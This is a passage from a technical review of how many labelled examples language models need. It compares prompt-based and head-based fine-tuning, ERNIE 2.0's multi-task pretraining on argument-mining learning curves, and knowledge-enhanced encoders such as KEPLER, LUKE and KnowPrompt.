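### Sixteen examples per class

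On 12 of the 15 tasks Gao and colleagues tested, RoBERTa-large did better with a handwritten prompt than with a head. The table shows six of the 15, including the three on which the head did better. Scores are accuracies, except for paraphrase (F1) and grammatical judgement (a correlation multiplied by 100).

| Task | Prompt, no fine-tuning | Head, 16 per class | Prompt, 16 per class | Head, all data |
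|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 83.6 | 81.4 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 50.8 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 89.8 |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 51.3 | 54.4 | 69.1 | 80.9 |
| Question type (TREC) | 32.0 | 88.8 | 84.8 | 97.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 61.9 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 91.4 |
| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | 2.0 | 33.9 | 9.3 | 62.6 |

On film reviews, the prompted model did better with no labels than the classification head did with 32, so part of its advantage existed before fine-tuning. On RTE, the untuned model's accuracy was no better than guessing, but after 32 examples the prompted model led by almost 15 points, so it must have learned more from each example.

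Gao and colleagues suggest that prompts fail on grammatical judgement because many of the task's sentences are ungrammatical and so unlike pretraining text. They also say the method suits tasks with short inputs and few classes that fit naturally into a blank. A good pattern can be hard to write by hand. When they used another language model, T5, to generate patterns from the training examples, the score on question types rose from 84.8% to 88.2%, about the same as the head's.

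### The same measure across pretraining objectives

If a prompt helps by bringing fine-tuning closer to pretraining, then a pretraining objective closer to real tasks should make prompts more useful. Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) tested this with web pages in *HTLM*. Most pretraining text comes from the web, but developers usually strip out the HTML tags that identify a title, a list or a question. These tags resemble labels. For instance, a page's title often summarises its body, so a model that fills in missing titles practises summarising.

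HTLM was trained to fill in random stretches of text and markup removed from web pages. It started from the weights of BART, a 400-million-parameter model trained to reconstruct damaged plain text, and was trained for another 330,000 steps on 23 terabytes of simplified pages. For most gaps, the input included a rough hint of the missing stretch's length.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then calculated the average data advantage of prompts for HTLM, BART and T5, which learned to generate missing stretches of text. They took RoBERTa's values from Le Scao and Rush. All the models used the same patterns, except that HTLM's were wrapped in an HTML element.

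| Model | MNLI | BoolQ | CB | RTE | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 3,506 | 752 | 90 | 282 | −424 |
| T5-large | 5,010 | 650 | 150 | 300 | −220 |
| BART-large | 4,020 | 450 | 125 | 305 | −110 |
| HTLM | 6,025 | 855 | 255 | 840 | 45 |

HTLM has the highest value on every task, but the measure compares a prompt with a head inside the same model, so it doesn't show that HTLM needs fewer labels than the others. Suppose two models with prompts both need 500 examples to reach some score. With a head, one needs 1,000 and the other 3,000. The prompt is worth 500 examples to the first model and 2,500 to the second, yet a developer who uses prompts needs the same number of labels for either. A model can thus get a high value because its prompt works well or because its head works badly. BART, T5 and HTLM were built to generate text, so a head may suit them less well than it suits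 RoBERTa.

*HTLM* directly compares HTLM and RoBERTa on full training sets, where the two models are close. HTLM scored 90.3% on MNLI and RoBERTa 90.2%, but HTLM was behind on grammatical judgement, at 64.3 to 68.0. Finding out which model needs fewer labels would require plotting their prompted learning curves on the same axes.

HTLM's average of 255 examples for CB cannot be right if it was calculated using the original definition. The dataset has 250 training examples, of which Le Scao and Rush used about 200 for training, starting with sets of 10. A prompt could therefore save at most about 190 examples, if the head needed all 200 to match what the prompt achieved with 10. Training on all 250 would raise that limit only to 240. The curves may have been extended beyond the data, but the paper doesn't mention this.

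Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute all of that value to the pattern, which is also doubtful. On CB, HTLM's prompt was worth 255 examples more than a head, and also 255 more than a prompt with random first names in place of the label words. The prompt with names therefore had no advantage over the head, so the benefit came from the label words.

HTLM and BART are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and size. The value of a prompt was one and a half times as high for HTLM as for BART on MNLI, and nearly three times as high on RTE. Pretraining on markup may well have caused this, but HTLM also had much more training than BART and used a different style of prompt. The small positive value on WiC deserves little weight, because RoBERTa's value on that task was positive or negative depending on how the runs were combined.

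### Does the advantage persist?

For RoBERTa-large itself, newer results agree with the old ones. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, fine-tuned it both ways as baselines for a method of their own. These are average accuracies on 11 datasets, eight of them with two classes:

| Labelled examples | 16 per class | 64 | 128 | 512 | Up to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
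| Head (%) | 84.7 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 93.2 | 94.7 |
| Prompt (%) | 90.5 | 91.9 | 92.8 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Gap (points) | 5.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The accuracy gap nearly closes, but the head still needs three to four times as many labelled examples to match the prompt. By interpolation on a logarithmic axis, it needs roughly 250 examples to match the prompt with 64, about 420 to match it with 128, and about 1,700 to match it with 512. A head start alone would not explain such a steady ratio, so prompts seem to make each example as useful as three or four without a prompt. These are rough figures, read from averages over quite different datasets. Uddin and colleagues also used up to 1,024 further labelled examples to choose training settings in all but the first column, so the true number of labels used was much higher.

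On six other datasets, most with five or more classes, the prompt beat the head by 3.8 points with 16 examples per class and by about one point with 512. Grammatical judgement was again an exception with 16 examples per class, where the head scored 69.9% and the prompt 57.8%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 69.1%.

RoBERTa dates from 2019, and the evidence for more recent models is thinner. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) fine-tuned the larger ModernBERT on seven full datasets. The version that filled in a blank averaged 84.7 and the version with a head 84.4. The first had also been trained on 20 million examples of other tasks, so even this small difference may not come from the prompt.

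In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025) compared decoders that used a classification head with decoders that generated the label as text. The best models of each kind did not differ significantly on two patent datasets, and neither approach was consistently better on news topics. When models generated the label, their scores depended on the output format. On the five-class patent task, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.75 when it had to answer with a letter and 0.85 when it had to produce a formatted list.

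Sood and Savelka (2026, *Punching Above Their Weight*) even found an advantage for the head in very small decoders. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA on five multiple-choice tasks. With 0.6 billion weights, the head was 2.2 to 3.1 points better than generating the answer's letter on four of the tasks. With 4 or 8 billion weights, no difference was significant. However, the inputs differed as well as the output layers, because the head scored each possible answer separately, while the generating model read all the answers at once and named one by its letter. As label words, letters are also nearly as arbitrary as first names.

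None of these three studies plotted learning curves. Sood and Savelka's smallest training set had 1,119 examples, and on it the two routes scored about the same even in the smallest model. With RoBERTa-large, the two routes were already within about half a point of each other at 512 examples, so a similar result in newer models with over a thousand examples isn't evidence that prompts have stopped helping when labels are scarce.

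## Multi-task pretraining built from text: ERNIE 2.0 against RoBERTa

Multi-task pretraining trains a model on several objectives. Developers can often derive the labels for these objectives from the text itself, as the Chinese search company Baidu did for its encoder ERNIE 2.0. On argument mining, ERNIE 2.0 needed between a third and just over half as many labelled examples as RoBERTa to come within 5% of its best score. This comparison is one of the few between pretraining methods to include full learning curves, but the two models differ in more than their objectives.

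### Seven tasks with automatic labels

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *ERNIE 2.0* that the usual objectives mainly teach a model which words and sentences occur together. They also wanted the model to learn about names, the order of sentences and the relations between sentences, so they built seven tasks whose labels a program can produce without annotators.

| Level | Task | What the model predicts |
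|---|---|---|
| Words | Knowledge masking | Hidden phrases and names, each as a whole |
| Words | Capitalisation | Whether a word starts with a capital letter |
| Words | Word and document | Whether a word also appears elsewhere in the document |
| Structure | Sentence reordering | The original order of a shuffled paragraph |
| Structure | Sentence distance | Whether two sentences are neighbours, come from separate places in one document, or come from different documents |
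| Meaning | Discourse relation | How one sentence relates to the next, for example as a contrast |
| Meaning | Search relevance | Whether users who typed a query clicked on a title, saw it without clicking, or neither |

Knowledge masking comes from the first ERNIE, discussed later. Sentence reordering is a classification task with one class for each possible order. If a program cuts each paragraph into one, two or three segments, there are 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 classes.

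The labels for discourse relations come from linking words. Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019), in *Mining Discourse Markers for Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning*, sampled 8.5 billion pairs of consecutive sentences from web pages and looked for those whose second sentence began with a linking word and a comma. They removed the word and used it as the label. Given "Nuclear plants emit little carbon. Therefore, we should build more", a model would see both sentences without "Therefore" and have to predict the missing word. The final collection covers 174 linking words, with at least 10,000 pairs for each.

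Baidu had search records for Chinese but none for English. The English model it released used five of the seven tasks, leaving out search relevance and sentence distance.

### Adding tasks in stages

A model trained on tasks one after another tends to get worse at the earlier ones. Training on all of them at once prevents this, but then every task has to be ready at the start. Sun and colleagues instead add one task at each stage and keep training on the earlier ones. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights. All tasks share the same encoder, and each has its own loss.

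In a small test with four tasks, every task received 50,000 training steps in total, divided as follows:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge masking | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Capitalisation | – | 30,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Word and document | – | – | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentence reordering | – | – | – | 50,000 |

After fine-tuning on MNLI, the large sentence-inference task, the model trained in stages scored 79.0. A model trained on all four tasks together scored 78.7, and one trained on them strictly one after another scored 77.3. The staged model beat the jointly trained one by 0.3 points on film reviews and 1.0 on paraphrases. Forgetting therefore lowered the MNLI score by more than a point, but staging improved little on ordinary joint training. Sun and colleagues did not include a model trained on masking alone, so we cannot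 tell from this test whether the other three tasks helped.

The smaller version of ERNIE 2.0 averaged 80.6 on the GLUE tasks, compared with 78.3 for the smaller version of BERT, which also has 12 layers. But ERNIE 2.0 was also pretrained on more text. Its English pretraining data totalled 7.9 billion tokens, 62% of them from Reddit conversations.

### Learning curves on three datasets

Schiller and colleagues compared ERNIE 2.0 with the smaller version of RoBERTa. Both models have 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. They built a new dataset, the FS150T-Corpus, which has 144 sentences on each of 150 topics and follows Stab and colleagues' labelling instructions. They also used two existing argument-mining datasets, the IAM-Corpus with three classes and the IBM-Corpus with two.

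They fine-tuned both models on training sets of up to 22,396 examples, mostly in steps of 480. Each run made five passes through its training set. They used six random seeds at every size and averaged the best three, because scores on small training sets were unstable.

| Dataset | Model | Best macro F1 | Examples at best score | Examples for 95% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS150T | ERNIE 2.0 | .6617 | 12,000 | 1,920 |
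| FS150T | RoBERTa | .6526 | 13,920 | 4,320 |
| IAM | ERNIE 2.0 | .5694 | 10,560 | 1,920 |
| IAM | RoBERTa | .5599 | 12,903 | 5,760 |
| IBM | ERNIE 2.0 | .7937 | 22,396 | 3,360 |
| IBM | RoBERTa | .8009 | 16,800 | 6,240 |

On FS150T, the target for ERNIE 2.0 is 0.95 × .6617 = .6286, and the smallest tested training set that reached it had 1,920 examples. To reach its own targets, RoBERTa needed 2.3 times as many examples as ERNIE 2.0 on FS150T, 3 times as many on IAM and 1.9 times as many on IBM.

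By eye, the curves appear to bend at fewer examples than most of these figures. Schiller and colleagues place the bend at a macro F1 of about .60 on FS150T (between 960 and 1,920 examples), about .55 on IAM (1,920 examples) and about .70 on IBM (960 examples). Those scores are between 88% and 97% of ERNIE 2.0's best, so judging by eye amounted to a looser rule on FS150T and IBM and a slightly stricter one on IAM.

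IAM has the lowest scores, probably because its classes are so uneven. A classifier that always chose the most common class would score .3204, which implies about 92% of the test sentences belong to that class. If the training data are similar, 1,920 examples contain only about 145 sentences from the other two classes combined.

The training-set sizes at which the models peaked are much less informative than the 95% figures. The later part of the curve is nearly flat, and Schiller and colleagues tested about 36 sizes, so small random differences could easily decide which one came out best. This weakens their conclusion that ERNIE 2.0 can reach its maximum on FS150T with over 30% less training data.

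### The same score for both models

Each target in the table is relative to the model's own best score, so the ratios do not directly measure data advantage. On FS150T, RoBERTa's target was .6200, lower than ERNIE 2.0's. RoBERTa needed more than 3,840 examples to reach .6200 and ERNIE 2.0 needed at most 1,920, so ERNIE 2.0's data advantage at that score is at least 2. The same reasoning gives an advantage of at least 2.75 on IAM, at a score of .5319.

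On IBM, the relative rule overstates ERNIE 2.0's data advantage over RoBERTa. ERNIE 2.0's best score was lower than RoBERTa's, so its target was lower too (.7540 against .7609). Between the bend and its target, ERNIE 2.0's score rose by roughly three points with each doubling of the labelled data, and RoBERTa's rose by a little over two. At those rates, if both models had the same target, whether .7540 or .7609, ERNIE 2.0's advantage would be a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

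The two models' best scores differ by less than a point on every dataset, and the gap between their curves narrowed as labels accumulated, so ERNIE 2.0 does not seem to have a higher maximum score. Its advantage seems more like having a fixed number of extra labelled examples, which would affect the score less as labels accumulated. However, the gap could also narrow this way if each labelled example were two or three times as useful to ERNIE 2.0 throughout. Comparing how many examples each model needs to reach several different scores would separate the two explanations, since the ratio between those numbers would shrink at higher scores only if the advantage were a fixed number of examples.

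The scores at zero examples reveal nothing about pretraining, because both models' new classification heads were still guessing.

### What the labels cost

Crowd workers labelled the 21,600 sentences of FS150T for $3,266, or about 15 cents each. Schiller and colleagues calculate that labelling 1,920 sentences would have cost $290, a saving of $2,976. However, they compare ERNIE 2.0's training examples with the whole corpus, including the development and test sentences, which a project would still have to label.

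The choice of encoder accounts for only a small part of the saving. RoBERTa's 4,320 examples would have cost $653, so using ERNIE 2.0 saved about $363. The rest came from stopping at 95% of the best score, which is possible with either model.

### Many topics, few sentences each

Schiller and colleagues also asked whether it is better to label many sentences on a few topics or a few sentences on many. Using only ERNIE 2.0, they held the training set at a fixed size, between 960 and 5,760 examples, and increased the number of topics.

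More topics helped on all three datasets. The largest improvements were 1.1 points on FS150T and 1.6 on IAM, both with 960 examples, and 1.9 on IBM with 1,440. These figures are read from trend lines through noisy results. The benefit shrank as the training set grew on FS150T and IAM, perhaps because a larger set is already more varied, but stayed about the same on IBM.

These gains are small but usually cost nothing. ERNIE 2.0 gains about three points on IBM each time the number of labelled sentences doubles, so 1.9 points is roughly the gain from labelling 50% more sentences. Schiller and colleagues recommend covering up to 160 topics, with between a few dozen and 100 sentences on each.

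In a second experiment, Schiller and colleagues compared FS150T with Stab and colleagues' corpus, which covers only eight topics but has far more sentences on each. They fine-tuned ERNIE 2.0 on each corpus and tested each model on both. The table shows macro F1.

| Trained on | Tested on the eight-topic corpus | Tested on FS150T |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-topic corpus | .6980 | .6292 |
| FS150T | .7243 | .6585 |

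Even on the other corpus's test data, training on FS150T gave a result 2.6 points better than training on that corpus. Usually a model does best on test data from the corpus it was trained on. No test topic appeared in training, so the model had to recognise arguments about subjects it had no labels for, and training on many subjects would help with that. The corpora also differ in when and how people collected the sentences, so the number of topics may not explain the whole difference.

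The figure of 1,920 examples comes from a dataset designed to be varied. A model fine-tuned on the same number of examples about a handful of topics would probably score lower on new topics.

### Other explanations for ERNIE 2.0's lead

ERNIE 2.0's lead over RoBERTa may come from its tasks, its text or the way Schiller and colleagues fine-tuned the two models.

The reason might be the kind of text ERNIE 2.0 was trained on. Most of its English data was conversation from Reddit, where users often give reasons for and against things. The amount of text can't be the reason, because RoBERTa had several times as much.

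One of the tasks is also unusually close to argument mining. The ten most frequent linking words in Sileo and colleagues' collection include "however", "hence", "nevertheless" and "therefore", which people use when they argue. A model that has practised supplying them has had something like early training in the target task. If ERNIE 2.0's lead comes from that practice, it might have no such advantage at sorting emails.

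It is less clear what a model learns from this practice. To test this, Sileo and colleagues replaced the second sentence in each pair with a random one that had followed the same linking word elsewhere. An LSTM trained on these scrambled pairs did almost as well on other tasks as one trained on the real pairs, averaging 85.9 against 86.2. It had apparently learned what sort of sentence tends to follow a linking word such as "therefore", but little about how two sentences are connected. That could still help with argument mining, where the classifier has to recognise a reason in a single sentence.

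ERNIE 2.0 may also suit a classification head better. The head relies on the opening-marker vector to represent the whole text. ERNIE 2.0's pretraining included tasks that directly train the vector to do this, such as sentence reordering, while RoBERTa was pretrained only to predict hidden words. RoBERTa's shortfall would then be partly due to the head, and prompt-based fine-tuning might remove much of it, but Schiller and colleagues did not try prompts.

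Models trained on more examples also trained for longer. With five passes and batches of eight, a model makes 1,200 updates on 1,920 examples and 2,700 on 4,320. When RoBERTa reached its target, it had had more labels and more updates, and either could explain the result, as in the earlier experiments with BERT on the paraphrase task. Schiller and colleagues also chose the learning rate on the full training sets, so it may not have suited small ones.

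Averaging the best three of six seeds also raises the noisy scores on small training sets most, which makes both curves seem to level off at smaller training sets. The effect on the comparison depends on which model was less stable. If three of RoBERTa's six runs failed at some training set size and none of ERNIE 2.0's did, the published averages would leave out the failed runs, and ERNIE 2.0's lead for someone who trains a model once would be larger than the published one.

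### A more controlled test

Isolating the effect of the objective would require pretraining two otherwise identical models, one by masked language modelling (MLM) alone and one with extra tasks, and plotting both learning curves. Sun and colleagues did not do this for ERNIE 2.0. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, did the pretraining part of this experiment. They trained models the size of the smaller BERT on 10 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, adding 14 tasks to MLM one at a time, and fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE tasks.

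With MLM alone, the average score was 78.8. Training the same model again with a different seed changes the average by a standard deviation of up to about 0.3 points. Most of the tasks that resemble ERNIE 2.0's made little difference:

| Task added to MLM | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.8 |
| Capitalisation | 78.2 |
| Sentence distance | 78.7 |
| Order of two sentences | 79.1 |
| How often a word appears in the rest of the document | 79.2 |
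| BERT's original task: does the second sentence follow the first? | 77.5 |
| Finding each sentence's continuation among several candidates | 80.3 |

The last of these, a variant of an older method called Quick Thoughts, helped most. The model computes a vector at the opening marker of every sentence in a batch, and training makes each sentence's vector more similar to that of its true continuation than to those of the other candidates. BERT's own second task made results worse, which Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz attribute to its shallow content and to its splitting the input into two shorter texts. They left out discourse relations and search relevance, which need special datasets, so the task closest to argument mining remains untested.

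Combining tasks worked better than adding any one of them. The best mixture had three tasks: finding continuations, ordering sentences, and predicting how characteristic each word is of its document. *Multi-CLS BERT* (2022) later used this mixture as the starting point for its pretraining method. How the tasks were combined also mattered. ERNIE 2.0's staged schedule gave an average of 78.4, slightly worse than MLM alone. When MLM was part of every training step and only the other tasks came in stages, the average rose to 81.7. Adding all the losses from the start gave 81.4, so the stages contributed only 0.3 points.

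The eight GLUE tasks have very different numbers of labelled examples, so their results offer indirect evidence on whether extra objectives help more when labels are few. The last columns compare MLM alone with the best combination.

| Task | Training examples | MLM alone | With three more tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.3 | 81.7 | 1.4 |
| Matching questions (QQP) | 363,000 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 0.6 |
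| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 108,000 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 3.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 67,000 | 91.6 | 91.3 | −0.3 |
| Grammatical judgement (CoLA) | 8,500 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 2.4 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 5,700 | 84.9 | 88.5 | 3.6 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,500 | 86.9 | 89.2 | 2.3 |
| Sentence inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 9.8 |

The average gain is 1.3 points on the four tasks with the most labels and 4.5 on the four with the fewest. MNLI and RTE are almost the same task, so they are easier to compare than tasks that differ more. The extra objectives removed 7% of the errors on MNLI and 25% on RTE, which has less than a hundredth as many labels.

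ERNIE 2.0's gains over BERT closely resemble those that Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz found. On MNLI, its accuracy was 86.1% to BERT's 84.6%, or 10% fewer errors. On RTE, it was 74.8% to 66.4%, or 25% fewer errors. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz held the text constant, so the objectives alone can produce a pattern like this, where the benefit is largest when labels are scarce.

RTE is weak evidence for the argument, though. BERT's fine-tuning runs failed most often on this task in the experiments described earlier, and Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz allowed at most three passes and kept the best of three runs. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because all six ways of combining the tasks scored between 66.8 and 70.8. But the extra objectives may have made the model easier to fine-tune in a few updates, in which case longer training would have helped the MLM model catch up without more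 labels.

Fine-tuning both models on FS150T at several sizes, with enough updates at each size and results reported for every seed, would settle most of this. A third model with discourse relations among its pretraining tasks would show how much depends on their resemblance to argument mining. Each of the 2020 models took about six days to pretrain on four graphics processors, so the pretraining is practical.

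## Pretraining with knowledge about entities

Entities are named things such as people, places and works. The simplest way to teach a model about them is to mask whole names, which is one of ERNIE 2.0's tasks. Other methods use a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples such as (Blowin' in the Wind, composer, Bob Dylan). When the correct label depends on such a fact, a model that encoded the fact during pretraining should need fewer labelled examples. Published results partly support this, but few of the studies varied the number of labels, and the gains are smaller in models pretrained on more text.

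Two unrelated models from 2019 share the name ERNIE. According to *A Survey of Text Representation Methods and Their Genealogy* (2022), Baidu's ERNIE masks whole names and is the predecessor of ERNIE 2.0. Tsinghua University's ERNIE uses a knowledge graph, and its developers call the shared name a coincidence.

### How each method treats one sentence

The Tsinghua paper *ERNIE* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2019) uses the example "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962". The correct label for the relation between the person and the title is "composer" here, but "author" in "Bob Dylan wrote Chronicles: Volume One in 2004". The two sentences have the same structure, so a classifier needs information about which title is a song and which is a book.

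BERT's masking may hide "Dylan" and leave "Bob", which makes the missing word easy to guess. Baidu's *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) hides the whole name instead. The model then has to predict "Bob Dylan" from "wrote Blowin' in the Wind in 1962", which requires it to learn who wrote the song. This method needs only a program that finds names, not a knowledge graph.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect on the Chinese part of XNLI, a sentence-inference task. With a tenth of their pretraining text, accuracy was 76.8% when they masked single characters, 77.3% when they also masked phrases, and 77.6% when they added names. Using all the text raised this last figure to 78.4%. Masking phrases and names improved accuracy by only 0.8 points, the same gain as using ten times as much text.

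Tsinghua's ERNIE combines word vectors with entity vectors. An older method called TransE first computes a vector for each of 5 million entities in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. For a triple with first entity $h$, relation $r$ and second entity $t$, it tries to make the distance

$$d = \lVert h + r - t \rVert$$

small, so that the vector for the song plus the vector for "composer" ends up near the vector for Bob Dylan. Another program links names in the text to their Wikidata entries. Inside the model, a layer merges the vector $w$ of a name's first token with the vector $e$ of the linked entity,

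$$z = \sigma(W_t w + W_e e + b),$$

where $W_t$, $W_e$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. From $z$ the layer computes a new token vector and a new entity vector. In pretraining, Zhang and colleagues hid some of the links and trained the model to pick the right entity for each name from those in the passage. The developer still has to link names to entities when fine-tuning the model and using it.

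*LUKE* (2020) treats entities as separate items in the input. For a sentence that mentions Bob Dylan and a song, the input contains the sentence's words plus one item for Dylan and another for the song. LUKE's attention mechanism distinguishes words from entities. The model learned to predict hidden words and entities in Wikipedia, where hyperlinks show which words name which entity.

*KEPLER* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses the knowledge graph only in pretraining. It starts from the smaller RoBERTa and trains it on a masked language modelling loss and a knowledge graph loss at once. For the triple about the song, the encoder reads the opening of each entity's Wikipedia article and turns it into a vector. Training reduces the distance $d$ for true triples and increases it for triples in which a random entity replaces the right one. The finished model has the same structure as RoBERTa,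 so fine-tuning it requires no entity linking.

Two other methods add facts at fine-tuning and leave pretraining unchanged. K-BERT writes them into the text, as in "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind [instance of: song] in 1962". It restricts attention so that the inserted words directly affect only the name they describe. KELM (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds vectors from knowledge graphs after the encoder's last layer. One of these graphs, WordNet, records word meanings, so a search for "wind" would find several, including moving air and the act of coiling. KELM weights the meanings by how well they fit the context, and an empty entry allows it to ignore all of them.

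### Where knowledge should save labels

Labelled examples can teach a classifier that the writer of a song is its composer, but a thousand examples about other songs won't teach it whether an unfamiliar title is a song. Knowledge about entities could therefore improve a model's accuracy even when it has many labelled examples, as well as when it has few.

The argument-mining label for "Nuclear power cuts carbon emissions", by contrast, depends on whether the sentence gives a reason, and further facts about nuclear power hardly matter. ERNIE 2.0 needs far fewer labelled examples for argument mining, probably more because of its other pretraining tasks than because of masking names.

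The full-data results mostly fit this reasoning. The table gives F1 for the entity tasks, accuracy for inference and film reviews, and a correlation multiplied by 100 for sentence similarity.

| Model | Task | Without added knowledge | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua's ERNIE | Relation between two entities (FewRel) | 84.9 | 88.3 |
| Tsinghua's ERNIE | Type of an entity (Open Entity) | 73.6 | 75.6 |
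| Tsinghua's ERNIE | Sentence inference (MNLI) | 84.6 | 84.0 |
| Tsinghua's ERNIE | Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| KEPLER | Relation between two entities (TACRED) | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| KEPLER | Type of an entity (Open Entity) | 74.3 | 76.2 |
| KEPLER | Sentence inference (MNLI) | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| KEPLER | Film reviews (SST-2) | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| LUKE | Finding names (CoNLL-2003) | 92.5 | 94.3 |

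The comparisons for KEPLER and LUKE are more reliable. Both teams trained RoBERTa further on the same text as their own model, so the extra training text alone does not explain the gains. But in KEPLER's case, this training slightly lowered RoBERTa's scores. KEPLER beat the original RoBERTa by 1.3 points on TACRED and 0.8 on Open Entity.

On COPA, a small cause-and-effect dataset, KELM with WordNet scored 78.0% and the larger BERT scored 70.6%. This result does not fit the pattern, because COPA tests common sense, not facts about named entities. Knowledge of word meanings may help there, but Lu and colleagues took BERT's score from a public leaderboard, so differences in fine-tuning may also have contributed to the gap.

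### Results with few labels

Zhang and colleagues concluded that knowledge helps a model make full use of small training sets. Their model, ERNIE, beat BERT by 3.4 points on FewRel, which has 8,000 training examples, and by 2.0 points on TACRED, which has 68,124. But its lead was also 2.0 points on Open Entity, which has only 2,000. The larger lead on FewRel may have another cause, because FewRel was built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, which were also the sources of ERNIE's training data, although Zhang and colleagues removed the facts that appear in FewRel from the knowledge graph.

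Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on FewRel. They first trained each model on other relations, then gave it one or five examples of each of ten new relations. Like ProtoBERT, the classifier assigned each new sentence to the relation whose examples had the nearest average vector. The last two columns are for medical texts.

| Accuracy (%) | 1 example | 5 examples | Medical, 1 example | Medical, 5 examples |
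|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.7 | 92.3 | 50.8 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa, further trained on the same text | 76.4 | 91.7 | 48.6 | 72.2 |
| KEPLER | 81.1 | 92.7 | 51.9 | 73.6 |

On the general texts, KEPLER's lead over the original RoBERTa fell from 3.5 points with one example to 0.4 with five. KEPLER made 15% fewer errors with one example and 5% fewer with five, so its lead also shrank relative to the error rate. A few more labels seem able to replace this advantage. With a different classifier, which compared sentences in pairs, the lead fell only from 3.0 points to 2.1. On the medical texts, the lead did not shrink at all with the first classifier.

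Xu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *FewCLUE*, compared Baidu's ERNIE with a Chinese RoBERTa on nine tasks. Training sets had 32 examples for most tasks with two or three classes, and 240 to 928 for three topic tasks with many classes. Every task also had a labelled validation set, usually of the same size. Besides ordinary fine-tuning with a classification head, they used three methods designed for few labels:

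- PET uses handwritten prompts.
- P-tuning learns the prompt as a set of vectors instead of words.
- EFL turns each task into sentence inference by asking whether the text implies a description of the label, after first fine-tuning the model on a large inference dataset.

Each cell gives RoBERTa's accuracy first and ERNIE's second. The topic column averages accuracy over three tasks, in which the models classify scientific abstracts, news titles or app descriptions.

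| Method | Topics | Sentence inference | Product reviews | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification head | 39.1 / 50.2 | 33.0 / 32.0 | 65.4 / 66.5 | 44.1 / 48.3 |
| PET | 50.7 / 55.5 | 44.0 / 38.1 | 86.7 / 84.0 | 57.4 / 56.4 |
| P-tuning | 55.9 / 55.0 | 41.9 / 35.7 | 88.3 / 80.6 | 59.9 / 54.4 |
| EFL | 46.6 / 52.1 | 66.2 / 48.7 | 84.9 / 76.7 | 55.9 / 52.3 |

With EFL, ERNIE did better on the three topic tasks, by 3 to 9 points, and worse on four others, by 4 to 18 points. On the remaining two, the scores were within a point of each other. Across all four methods, ERNIE did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons on topics and worse in all four on sentence inference. This is the expected pattern, because knowing what a technical term or an app's name refers to should help with topics but not with inference.

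The averages over all nine tasks are less informative. With PET, ERNIE's average is lower than RoBERTa's only because of a task in which the model fills in missing idioms, where ERNIE scored 40.6% and RoBERTa 61.2%. Without that task, ERNIE would have led by 1.4 points.

It is also unclear how much of ERNIE's success on topics comes from masking names. The RoBERTa in this comparison, from *Revisiting Pre-Trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (2020), was already trained to predict whole words instead of single characters. ERNIE's pretraining text included Baidu's encyclopedia, news and forum posts, which may cover more of the topics than RoBERTa's.

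ERNIE's lead also depended on the fine-tuning method. On scientific abstracts, it led by 21.5 points with a classification head and by 0.6 points with P-tuning. Baidu had trained ERNIE to judge whether a conversation was real or fake, which may have suited it to fine-tuning with a classification head. Some of ERNIE 2.0's pretraining tasks may have had the same effect. Some of ERNIE's lead with a classification head may therefore be unrelated to entities.

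*KnowPrompt* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for relation extraction at 8, 16 and 32 examples per class. Its "knowledge" comes only from the wording of the labels. For example, the label "per:country_of_birth" implies that the first entity is a person and the second a country. Chen and colleagues used these words to set the starting vectors of a prompt for the larger RoBERTa, which had no knowledge-enhanced pretraining. The table shows F1.

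| Examples per class | 8 | 16 | 32 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED, classification head | 12.2 | 21.5 | 28.0 | 68.7 |
| TACRED, KnowPrompt | 32.0 | 35.4 | 36.5 | 72.4 |
| SemEval, classification head | 41.3 | 65.2 | 80.1 | 87.6 |
| SemEval, KnowPrompt | 74.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 | 90.2 |

On TACRED, KnowPrompt did better with 8 examples per class than the head did with 32, a data advantage of more than 4. Part of this advantage comes from using a prompt at all. But when Chen and colleagues gave the label vectors random starting values, KnowPrompt's score on SemEval fell from 74.3 to 52.5 with 8 examples per class, and only from 90.2 to 88.0 with all the data. The meaning of the labels therefore helped most when examples were scarce, and using it required no knowledge graph.

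Chen and colleagues included LUKE only in their comparison on full training sets. There it scored 72.7 on TACRED, slightly more than KnowPrompt.

### Models that have read more

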